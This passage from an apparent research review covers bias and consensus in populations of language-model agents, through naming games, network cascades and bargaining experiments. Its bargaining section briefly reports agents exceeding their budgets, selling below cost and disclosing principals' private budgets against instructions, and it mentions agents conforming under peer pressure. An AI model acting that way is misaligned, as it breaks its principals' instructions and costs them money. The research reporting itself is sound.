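Conflicting identities need not cause bias either. Chen and colleagues also had one model answer as a member of each of the two groups in the question and as a neutral person. The model compared these answers over several rounds, then decided without any identity. For both Llama models, this gave a lower average bias score than ordinary debate. Unlike the competing agents, the model was not told to make one group's answer win.

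### One agent, separate agents and agents that communicate

To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers need to compare one agent, several agents that work separately and several agents that exchange messages, all under the same conditions. Both multi-agent groups should combine their answers by the same rule, such as a majority vote. Comparing the single agent with the separate agents then shows the effect of collecting and combining more answers, while comparing the separate agents with the communicating ones shows the effect of communication.

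Researchers have to run the separate agents to find out how they would do, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and a calculation that treats them as independent can be badly wrong. According to *PACE* (2026), if K answers have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8 independent answers.

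Chen and colleagues come closest to this comparison, because they also took a majority vote over several separate answers from the same model. In vague scenes, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 0.078 with one answer, 0.088 with a vote and 0.034 with debate, so voting slightly increased bias and debate cut it by more than half. In clear scenes, the scores were 0.071, 0.064 and 0.118, so debate increased bias by about as much as it had reduced it in vague ones. With the larger Llama model, debate was less biased than the vote in both kinds of scene.

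However, the debating agents had another advantage because they could revise their answers and the voters could not. In a stricter test, the separate agents would get the same number of rounds, but each would reread only its own earlier answers. Both groups would also use about the same amount of computing, so that the effect of extra thinking is not mistaken for the effect of discussion.

Each of the three main studies would need a somewhat different test of whether interaction adds bias. For their chain, Li and colleagues could have one agent reread its own reasons three times and record which people gained at each step. Wu and colleagues could give the hidden note to several separate prediction agents and combine their estimates without a judge or a machine-learning program. The most informative test would probably repeat the competition between agents with conflicting identities, using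 current models. If agents ordered to defend their group gave as many stereotyped answers without seeing a rival's messages, the orders would be the cause. If most of the stereotypes appeared only after the agents read one another's arguments, interaction would have added bias that the single agents lacked.

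## Population size, and whether one agent's behaviour predicts the group's

Most experiments on social bias used ten agents or fewer, but an agent ecosystem could contain millions. If a group's behaviour changes with its size, a test with ten agents may not predict how a thousand will behave. Running a thousand agents before every release would be expensive, so developers would like to predict the group's behaviour from a single agent's responses. Researchers have studied both problems with very simple tasks, such as choosing between two words or deciding whether to share a post. These tasks are very different from lending or hiring, but they let researchers measure how an agent responds in every situation it might face within the task.

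### How the naming game works

The naming game is a model of how a population can settle on a shared word when nobody is in charge. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classic version, in which each agent keeps a list of words that starts empty. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker offers a word to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to the list. The population eventually agrees on one word. The number of steps this takes grows with the population size to the power of 1.5, so a population a hundred times larger needs about a thousand times as many steps.

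*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models played a version of a coordination game that researchers had already tried with human volunteers. A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random and showed each a list of letters in random order. Each agent chose a letter without knowing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent then learned what its partner had chosen. Its next prompt listed its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points.

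The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a group, so the agents had a reason to match their current partner but no reason to seek agreement across the population. With ten letters to choose from, groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still all settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round, while groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

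Some letters won far more often than others, although all ten were equally useful and each should have won about a tenth of the time. Individual bias was part of the reason. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A", which single agents overwhelmingly preferred from the start. But in the pool of ten letters, which did not include "A", groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 still favoured certain letters, even though single agents running on those models had no significant preference in their first choice. The evidence for those two models comes from only 27 and 20 runs, respectively.

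The researchers then reduced the pool to two letters, Q and M, to trace where the bias came from. In thousands of first choices, none of the four models showed a significant preference for either letter, but their groups settled on M more often than Q.

### A preference that appears at the third interaction

An agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M with probability 0.508 in its first interaction, when its memory was empty. In the second, it repeated its letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. Its chance of choosing M, averaged over the four possible memories, was 0.487, still not significantly different from one half.

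The agent nearly always follows that rule in the second interaction, so eight histories are likely by the third. The table groups them into four pairs, using figures from Flint Ashery and colleagues. Each row describes a history involving M and compares it with the same history with Q and M swapped.

| First two interactions | Chance of choosing M next | Chance of choosing Q next, with the letters swapped |
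|---|---|---|
| Chose M, then Q, with a mismatch each time | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Mismatch on Q, then a match on M | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Match on Q, then chose Q again and met M | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Match on M both times | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Every figure is higher for M than for Q, whereas the two columns would be the same if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over all eight histories, the chance of choosing M is 0.563. Nearly four fifths of the excess over 0.5 comes from the first row, where an agent has tried both letters and failed both times. Such an agent has no good reason to prefer either letter, but it is much more likely to go back to M than to Q.

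A small preference for M is enough to start shifting the group towards it. If partners choose M more often, an agent that chooses M is more likely to match, and after a match it almost always repeats its choice. The average of 0.563 probably understates the tendency to choose M in a real group, because some partners will already have played more often and will favour M more strongly.

Every number in the table comes from a single agent responding to a prompt that contains a history. A developer could write those eight histories by hand and find the preference for M without running a second agent. A test of the model's first choice would not detect this preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is "not easily deducible" from isolated agents, which is true if "isolated" means the agent has no history.

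### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the groups agreed spontaneously. They point out that the experiment's code contains the classic rule that agents discard other words after a match. This rule makes another match on the same word more likely, so they consider it trivial that the model picks that word again.

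Barrie and Törnberg worry more about data leakage, which occurs when researchers test a model on material from its training data. Researchers have published a great deal on coordination games, and a model trained on this work may simply reproduce the known result. Barrie and Törnberg gave the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that the players would converge on one option.

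Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in a *Reply* to the paper that the discarding rule is a standard part of the game and treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why one word wins more often. The table also shows that an early match does not settle an agent's later choices. An agent that had matched on Q switched to M 94% of the time if its next partner chose M.

To check for data leakage, the researchers asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every model answered one opponent. A player who expects to keep the same partner should stick to the first letter that works, and the models also recommended this. If agents in a population did so, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree.

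Even if every agent repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, the population would not move towards agreement. An agent with Q and an agent with M would swap letters whenever they met, so the number of agents on each letter would never change. Agreement on one of two letters must therefore come from how agents use longer histories, which is also where the preference for M appears.

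The *Reply* adds that the favoured option differs between models and that groups do not behave as if following a script. A few agents that always chose another letter could overturn an established convention, and some Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on the weaker letter abandoned it even without such agents.

Barrie and Törnberg show that agreement alone is weak evidence that agents invented a convention, because the models had already learned that repeating a successful choice works. But they do not discuss collective bias, and the *Reply* argues convincingly that knowing the theory of coordination games would not lead anyone to prefer M to Q. The *Reply* does not show that training data are irrelevant, since a model's preference for one letter over another presumably comes from its training in some way. Flint Ashery and colleagues also concede that it is difficult to test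 conclusively whether a prompt overrides a model's training data.

The dispute matters most to social scientists who want to use agents as substitutes for people. If a group of agents favours one supplier over an equally good one, the other supplier is harmed just as much whether or not the agents learned the habit from a textbook.

### From three agents to a million

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with groups of very different sizes, replacing the letters with eleven pairs of socially meaningful words, such as "man" and "woman" or "straight" and "gay". (Flint is Flint Ashery from the earlier paper.) The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model).

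Asking a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in large groups, so the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory. With two words and a memory of up to five interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. In the simulation, each agent looked up the probabilities for its current memory and used them to choose a word at random.

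This shortcut works only if the recorded probabilities match the model's actual behaviour. The 2025 preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, which has the same title, compares the two for 64 memories of Phi-4. The difference was statistically significant for four of them, and about three would be expected by chance. Simulated groups also came close to groups of live models in the three cases that the researchers ran both ways.

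Groups of 24 agents showed three kinds of collective bias. Some groups amplified a preference their members already had. Others developed a preference although their members were neutral, as the earlier groups had done with Q and M. Others reversed their members' preference. For instance, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

This bias is statistical, not social. The agents only needed to match and were not describing anyone, so it does not show how they would treat gay people. Flint and colleagues distinguish it from a conflict with human values.

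To isolate the effect of the game's rules, the researchers also simulated a simple naming game in which each agent has a fixed preference. This game can amplify a preference but cannot create or reverse one. Amplification therefore results partly from the rules, much like the effect of a majority vote. Whether preferences are created or reversed depends on how language models respond to their memories.

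Size made the outcome more predictable. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" grew as follows.

| Agents in the group | Share settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Small groups vary because of chance. If ten neutral agents each choose a word, the share choosing "African" will typically be about 16 percentage points above or below one half. In a group of a thousand, the typical difference is only 1.6 points. A small group can therefore settle on the less favoured word after a few lucky matches, but in a large group chance averages out and the slight bias in the agents' responses decides the result. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) likewise reports that larger populations and more informative messages suppress random drift in naming games.

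The population size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough when choosing between "short" and "tall", while Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" remained unpredictable until they had about 10,000 members. A company that tested groups of ten agents and saw mixed outcomes might conclude that its system was fair, even though a much larger deployment would produce the same outcome every time.

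Large Llama groups often failed to agree on one word for two of the pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", and kept using both. In the other cases, the main pattern held when the researchers changed the rewards, the length of the memory and the randomness of the choices. Bias also grew with population size when agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, although the researchers could not test this version on the same scale.

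### Predicting a large group from one agent's responses

Flint and colleagues also predicted the outcome without simulating individual agents. They used a mean-field equation, which replaces the random encounters in a population with their average effect. The equation becomes exact as the population grows without limit:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is currently k, for example "chose *her*, partner chose *his*", and the left side is the rate at which that share changes. The term −xₖ represents agents leaving this group, because every interaction adds a new line to their memory, and the double sum represents agents joining it. The sum covers every pair of memories i and j. When two agents meet at random, xᵢxⱼ is the chance that one has memory i and the other has memory j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the agent with memory i then has memory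 k.

The equation uses only the model's probabilities of choosing each word. If an agent's memory gives it a 0.9 probability of choosing "her" and its partner's probability is 0.2, the probability that both choose "her" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability that the agent chooses "her" and its partner "his" is 0.72, the probability of the reverse is 0.02, and the probability that both choose "his" is 0.08. These four numbers determine how likely each possible next memory is for the agent. With a table of the model's word-choice probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories, the researchers can calculate how the whole population will develop.

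The calculation also shows the states in which a population can stop changing. There are usually two, with everyone using one word or everyone using the other. A state is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. According to the preprint's figures, agreement on "White" is unstable in Llama groups when the alternative is "African", because even a small deviation grows. With GPT-4o, agreement on either word is stable, but large groups that start with empty memories always end up on "African".

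A population settling on a shared word is like a ball on a hillside between two valleys. The ball could rest in either valley, but it always rolls into the same one if it starts from the same place and nothing pushes it. Random encounters can push a small population into the other valley, but they have little effect on a large one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that population size can determine whether a shared word is a real norm, meaning one that could have turned out differently.

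With this method, the researchers successfully predicted the behaviour of their large groups from a single model's responses, which weakens one of the claims that accompanied the study. Quadir wrote in the university's press release that a model can pass its tests and still produce unwanted outcomes in a group, and that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it". The usual evaluations would miss the effect, but a researcher can deduce it from the individual agents and the rules by which they meet, so the bias is emergent only in the weak sense.

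### Why other large groups fail to agree

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) seems to find the opposite effect of size. In its experiments, agreement becomes harder as a group grows, and a group may become too large to agree at all.

The researchers gave half the agents in a group one opinion and half the other. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, then chose which opinion to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and received no reward for agreeing. The opinions had meaningless names, "k" and "z", which the researchers swapped at random to cancel out any preference for one letter.

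For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed the formula

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

As in Okawa's model of debate, m is the balance of opinion, from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first opinion, so m is 0.2. The next agent chooses that opinion 69% of the time if β is 2, which strengthens the majority, but only 55% of the time if β is 0.5, which weakens it. A majority can sustain itself only if β is greater than 1.

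Complete agreement requires a stronger force in a larger group. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). To keep the expected number of dissenters at about one or less, this probability must be at most about 2% in a group of 50 and 0.1% in a group of 1,000. The required β is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

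The actual β of most models fell as the list of agents grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups running on Llama 3 70B could no longer reach agreement within a reasonable time at about 30 members, and those running on GPT-4o at about 80. The limit for GPT-4 Turbo was around 1,000. At that size, the largest they tested, the β of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required value. The limit therefore depends heavily on the model, and it may be much higher for current ones. The researchers found no similar decline in simple counting tasks, so the decline in the weaker models' β was probably not just due to miscounting.

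GPT-4o agents failed to agree in large groups in the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, but always agreed on the same word in the naming game. The most likely explanation is that the agents received different amounts of information. In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time and remembers only five interactions, so its prompt is as short in a population of a million as in a population of ten. Its responses therefore stay the same, and only the role of luck changes. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, the prompt grows with the group, and the agent follows the majority less as the prompt gets longer.

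The two studies also measure different things. De Marzo and colleagues measured whether a group agrees, after removing the preference for either option. Flint and colleagues measured which option a group chooses when it agrees, and rewarded each successful match. Both results could therefore hold for the same model. A shopping service in which agents exchange opinions in pairs might become more uniform as it grows, while one that shows every agent the full list of opinions might become less uniform.

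ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* quotes De Marzo's broader warning from this work that individually aligned agents can settle into "stable, collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026) similarly warns that well-coordinated agents can all agree on a wrong decision. These experiments show only that agents can agree without a reason, because the choice between "k" and "z" had no right answer. The warning is still plausible, given how often models give up correct answers under peer pressure.

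A developer who measured β by showing a single model a list of ten agents would, for most models, overestimate how strongly the model follows the majority in a group of 500. To measure that, the developer would have to show the model a list of 500 agents, though all of them could be invented.

### Two contacts out of ten, twenty out of a hundred

In the naming game, any agent can meet any other, but on a social network some agents follow three accounts and others follow a hundred. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the naming game to networks by reusing the probabilities that Flint and colleagues recorded. This assumes that an agent responds in the same way wherever it is in the network, which is reasonable if it still sees only one partner at a time, but less so if it can see what all its contacts have done.

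In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this with agents that decided whether to share a political post. Two of the four posts were about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights. Each network had 1,000 agents. A few shared the post at the start, and the program then showed each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. An agent that declined could decide again whenever more of those accounts shared the post.

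The researchers measured f(m, k), the probability that a single agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They prompted the model 200 times for each combination of m and k.

An agent that learned that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, which is the same proportion, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. With about 150 contacts, the agent was more likely than not to share a post once 8–12% of them had shared it.

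A post's content also mattered, especially for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared the post about gun rights, the agent shared it with a probability of 0.82. For each of the other three posts, the probability was at most 0.23. A developer who tested the model on migration alone would have badly underestimated how easily the gun post could spread.

To predict a cascade, Baumann and Starnini also had to allow for repeated chances to share. The probability that an agent has shared a post by the time m of its contacts have done so is

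F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If the probabilities of sharing after one, two and three contacts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability that the agent declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the probability that it shares the post at some point is 0.496. The researchers put these values into an existing mean-field theory of cascades, along with the number of contacts agents had in each network.

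The predictions closely matched simulations in which a language model made every decision, both in how far a post spread and in how many agents had to share it at the start before it reached most of the network. The largest discrepancy was for the post about the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Predictions that ignored the number of contacts did much worse. In one test, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses so that only the proportion of sharing contacts mattered. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, this version predicted that a post would spread widely almost regardless of how many agents shared it at first. In the full simulations, between 6% and 15% of the agents had to share it first, depending on the post. Part of the error came from using a plain average, which gave rare, well-connected agents far too much weight, but weighted averages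 also produced errors. Predictions based on a response measured only in a large group also failed.

These results show that researchers have to measure the right things, but they are weaker evidence that real groups of agents are predictable. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that good predictions were to be expected, because each simulated agent knew only the post, m and k, and they had measured its response to all three. They used one small model, Mistral 7B, with one prompt and four posts. The agents had no memory, did not know who had shared the post and read no arguments for or against it.

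Even so, the measurements took about two million queries per post. The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the largest number of contacts any agent has, so a network with much better-connected agents would need far more of them. A developer would also need to know the network in advance, and real networks change as accounts come and go.

### What single-agent tests can predict

These experiments contradict the strict version of the model-level view, which relies on tests without any history or messages. Single agents running on the four models that Flint and colleagues tested had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his". Yet groups running on Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", a difference that no test of the models' first choices could have predicted.

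The wider version, which lets developers script what other agents say and do, is much better supported. In the naming game and on the social networks, researchers could predict the group's behaviour from a single model's responses, as long as they measured those responses in situations the agents would meet. This also suggests why a forecast from small groups would have failed for Claude Opus 4.8 in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. A developer would have had to measure the model in the larger group's setting.

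But in addition to the model's responses, a forecast of the group's behaviour must account for the number of agents, who meets whom and what each agent can see. The companies that deploy the agents usually decide these other factors, though in an open ecosystem nobody decides all of them. The same model can produce mixed results in groups of ten agents and a certain result in groups of a thousand, so its developer cannot certify it as unbiased for every use.

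Measuring every situation also quickly becomes impossible. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent has 1,365 possible memories. With ten words, as in the original experiment, the same length of memory allows about ten billion, and agents that exchange free text can have practically unlimited histories. Researchers therefore need simplified models of an agent that keep only the details that matter. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), for example, fits a rule with a few adjustable numbers to a single agent's decisions and uses it to predict how outcomes change with group size. One of its cautions is that such a rule can fit small groups by accident.

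The wording of the prompt is another source of error. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* notes that any choice of words can make a listener more or less willing to accept a new name. It also cites related work in which different wordings changed the measured responses but left the general pattern of group behaviour much the same. Forecasts of the general pattern may therefore be more reliable than forecasts of the exact share or tipping point.

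Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model that did not change during the experiment. In a real ecosystem, an agent running on Claude may deal with one running on Gemini, and either developer may update its model at any time. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) partly addresses this with naming games that mix models from seven families. The stronger model's convention took over, apparently because larger models stick more firmly to whichever convention most of their memory supports. The study leaves open whether researchers can measure this tendency in a model before it joins a group.

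In a good test, researchers would first measure several current models separately, using the same scripted histories. They would then publish a forecast for groups that mix the models in different proportions, before running any of those groups. The mean-field equation can in principle handle such a mixture if it has a separate table of responses for each model. If the forecast failed even though the models had not changed, the scripts would have missed something that matters when different models interact, such as a tendency to trust agents with a similar writing style.

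Halfway through, the researchers could update one of the models, let some agents leave and give the rest longer memories. They would then measure the agents again and make a new forecast. If the new forecast succeeded where the old one failed, developers could keep relying on single-agent tests but would have to repeat them whenever the population changed. If the new forecast failed too, developers would have to test the group itself.

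## Do stronger agents take more from weaker ones?

In the naming game, two agents win or lose together, so neither can gain at the other's expense. In a bargain, both gain if they agree, but they compete over the terms. Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at $100 and its owner would accept as little as $60. A sale creates a surplus of $40, the difference between those two amounts. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off, and each dollar added to the price moves a dollar of the surplus from the buyer to the seller.

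A small disadvantage adds up over many deals. Suppose a shop's agent makes 250 purchases a year, each with a surplus of $40. An evenly matched agent would win half, or $20. The shop's agent wins 40%, or $16, so the shop loses $4 per deal and $1,000 over the year. No single deal looks unfair, because $4 is well within the normal range of haggling. The shop also can't work out its share, because it doesn't know what each good cost the seller.

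An agent can also lose by bargaining too hard. If the two sides fail to agree, they lose the whole $40 they could have split, so an experiment has to count failed deals as well as compare prices.

### Haggling over electronics, cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Only the buyer knew its budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

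The main measure was the price reduction rate, which is the discount as a share of the retail price. If a car with a retail price of $30,000 sells for $27,000, the rate is 10%. Buyers want a high rate and sellers a low one.

Six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, negotiated against one another and against the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions won bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers.

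The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. The discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. GPT-3.5 was the weakest bargainer and may have given way to every other model, but the pattern also held for DeepSeek-R1. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled on an average discount of 6.1%. Replacing the seller with a weaker model raised the discount to as much as 17.4%, while replacing the buyer with a weaker model lowered it only to 3.0%.

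Zhu and colleagues do not explain this difference. One reason may be that only the seller knew how far the price could fall. The starting point, a discount of 6.1%, probably mattered too, because a weak buyer can lose only that much before it pays the full retail price, while a weak seller can lower its price all the way to the wholesale cost.

Compared with DeepSeek-R1 negotiating against a copy of itself, buyers with weaker agents paid 1–2% more and sellers with weaker agents received 7–14% less. The percentage effect on profit is larger than on price. If a good costs the seller $70 and its price falls from $94 to $81, revenue falls by 14% but profit falls by more than half. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must dominate these figures. They also cover only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. OpenAI's o3, which got the best prices overall, closed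 fewer deals than average.

Some agents lost money by breaking explicit instructions. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases, and as a seller it sold below cost in 7.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. Many buyers also revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. Sellers then moved their offers towards that budget, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted.

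Even without such errors, buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first affordable price. The average discount fell by nearly nine points as the budget grew. A rich principal who sets a high limit may therefore pay more than a poor one with the same agent, but can avoid this by stating a lower limit.

All nine models are now old, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. The sizes of these gaps are therefore a poor guide to current agents.

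### Newer models with a surplus that can grow

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models in a different kind of bargain. A retailer buys goods that cost the manufacturer $30 each and sells them for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high or low. The two agents negotiate a quantity and a total payment, and they have less profit to split if they choose the wrong quantity. The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

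A model that splits the surplus fairly evenly with a copy of itself may still exploit a weaker model. Liang and Xu write that "capability promotes balanced outcomes rather than partisan ones", but they base this on OpenAI models that each bargained with a copy of themselves over more profitable goods. Buyers running on GPT-5.2 won 41% of the surplus, while those running on the older GPT-4o-mini won 67%.

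The researchers tested this directly by pairing GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives the average profit per deal.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 |

The stronger model took more as both buyer and seller. When GPT-5.2 replaced one of two GPT-5-mini agents in a deal, the combined profit rose by $61 to $72, but the remaining GPT-5-mini earned $93 less as a buyer and $97 less as a seller. GPT-5.2 therefore gained all of the extra profit and some that its partner would otherwise have earned.

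Here too, the seller's model mattered somewhat more. Upgrading the seller moved the split by about 11 percentage points on average, and upgrading the buyer moved it by about 7. Both sides knew the production cost and the buyer had the private information, so the seller's secret knowledge of costs probably doesn't fully explain the earlier result. However, this test covered only one pair of models.

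The pattern was less simple between models from different companies. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max bargained with one another, Gemini won 57% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 won 49% and Qwen won 44%, averaged over the buyer and seller roles. Qwen won 60% as a buyer but only 27% as a seller. Equally strong agents can also split the surplus very unequally. When two copies of Qwen bargained, the buyer took 91%.

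Liang and Xu conclude that a model's rank does not predict who gains when the agents come from different companies. But all three models in this comparison were their companies' flagships, and the researchers never paired a flagship with another company's small model. The results show that models of similar rank can bargain very differently, but not that a large difference in strength stops mattering. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* says the early evidence shows "predictable losses" for the weaker agent. That is fair for the two OpenAI models but too strong for agents from different companies.

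Weak agents could also lose money through their own mistakes. The oldest models from the three companies agreed to deals that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0% for the flagships. In one case, a buyer offered $2,400 for goods it could expect to resell for about $2,161, and described this as leaving a small profit. Ordinary code could have checked the arithmetic before the agent signed.

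### Suppliers that treat every agent alike

In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, each starting with 100,000 yuan. Fixed rules determined every supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only put those decisions into words. An agent scored 1 for buying at the supplier's lowest acceptable price and 0 for paying the public reference price. Accepting every opening offer would have scored 0.50.

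The averages ranged from 0.60 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.7. Fan and colleagues report a spread of 0.204 across models but only 0.051 across six types of honest supplier. This suggests that the agent matters more than the supplier, but the comparison depends on how different the researchers made the suppliers. Agents also avoided the toughest type, which made up 11% of the honest suppliers but received 4.8% of the money spent on them.

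Every agent faced the same rules, so the experiment measures bargaining skill cleanly. But strong and weak agents never meet in it, so it cannot show how much the strong take from the weak. The best bargainer, Opus 4.7, also did not end up the richest. It finished the year with 259,000 yuan, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 0.67, had about 1.43 million.

### What else moves the split

The three studies also gave agents different instructions, and instructions can outweigh the choice of model. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient it was. A deal delayed by one round keeps 90% of its value for an agent with a patience of 0.9, and 40% for an agent with a patience of 0.4. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were paired, the buyer's share rose from about 26% when the seller was more patient to about 67% when the buyer was. Changing the models moved the share by only 17 points.

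People with cheap agents might benefit from instructing them to be more patient, which is free. But the prompts told each agent how patient the other was, and a real opponent would have no reason to believe an agent that claimed to be patient. Even with this information, patience, the models' rank and the other planned differences together explained only about 15% of the variation in how copies of the same model split the surplus.

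Agents may also fail to use a strong position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested older models, giving some agents a good alternative to the deal and little time pressure, and others a poor alternative and a tight deadline. The agents generally conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. A result about who wins in one setting may therefore depend on whether the models understood their position.

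How well an agent does also depends on what its opponents believe it is. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bargained in groups, some of them under the label "AI". In mixed groups, people labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human. They did not know their own label, so the others must have treated them differently. An agent that bargains as well as a person could therefore still get worse terms from people.

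### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how agents of unequal strength trade on behalf of real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded over Slack without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

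For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that because the agents chose their own deals, the estimates of the price differences might be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

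The participants didn't reliably notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's.

With so few people, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial can't rule out that some of them sensed a disadvantage. But they had a better chance of noticing one than most customers would, because they saw the results of all four markets side by side, while someone who sells a bicycle through an agent normally sees only one price.

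Nobody lost money by having Haiku, because the company carried out only the trades from one of the markets in which everyone had Opus. The participants learned this after they had given their ratings. They were volunteers trading with colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Companies that compete for profit might use a stronger agent more ruthlessly.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its chance of a sale or the prices it paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. This suggests that people with Haiku could not easily have made up for its weakness with a tougher instruction. However, Liang and Xu cite a study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which different people wrote instructions for the same model, and the results varied considerably from person to person. People who write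 better instructions may therefore have an advantage even when everyone has the same agent.

### A steady gap or a growing one

A capability gap exists before two agents meet, because one of them is the better bargainer. A widening gap is one that increases as they keep dealing with each other. In the invented example, the shop loses $4 on each of 250 deals, so its total loss rises to $1,000 but the gap per deal stays the same. If the loss per deal instead grew by 0.5% each time, it would reach almost $14 on the 250th deal, and the total would be about $1,980. After ten deals, the two cases would look almost identical.

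A gap could widen if the stronger agent learned how far its partner would give way, or if its principal spent the profits on a better model or more agents. The gap could also shrink if the weaker agent learned from its mistakes or its principal replaced it.

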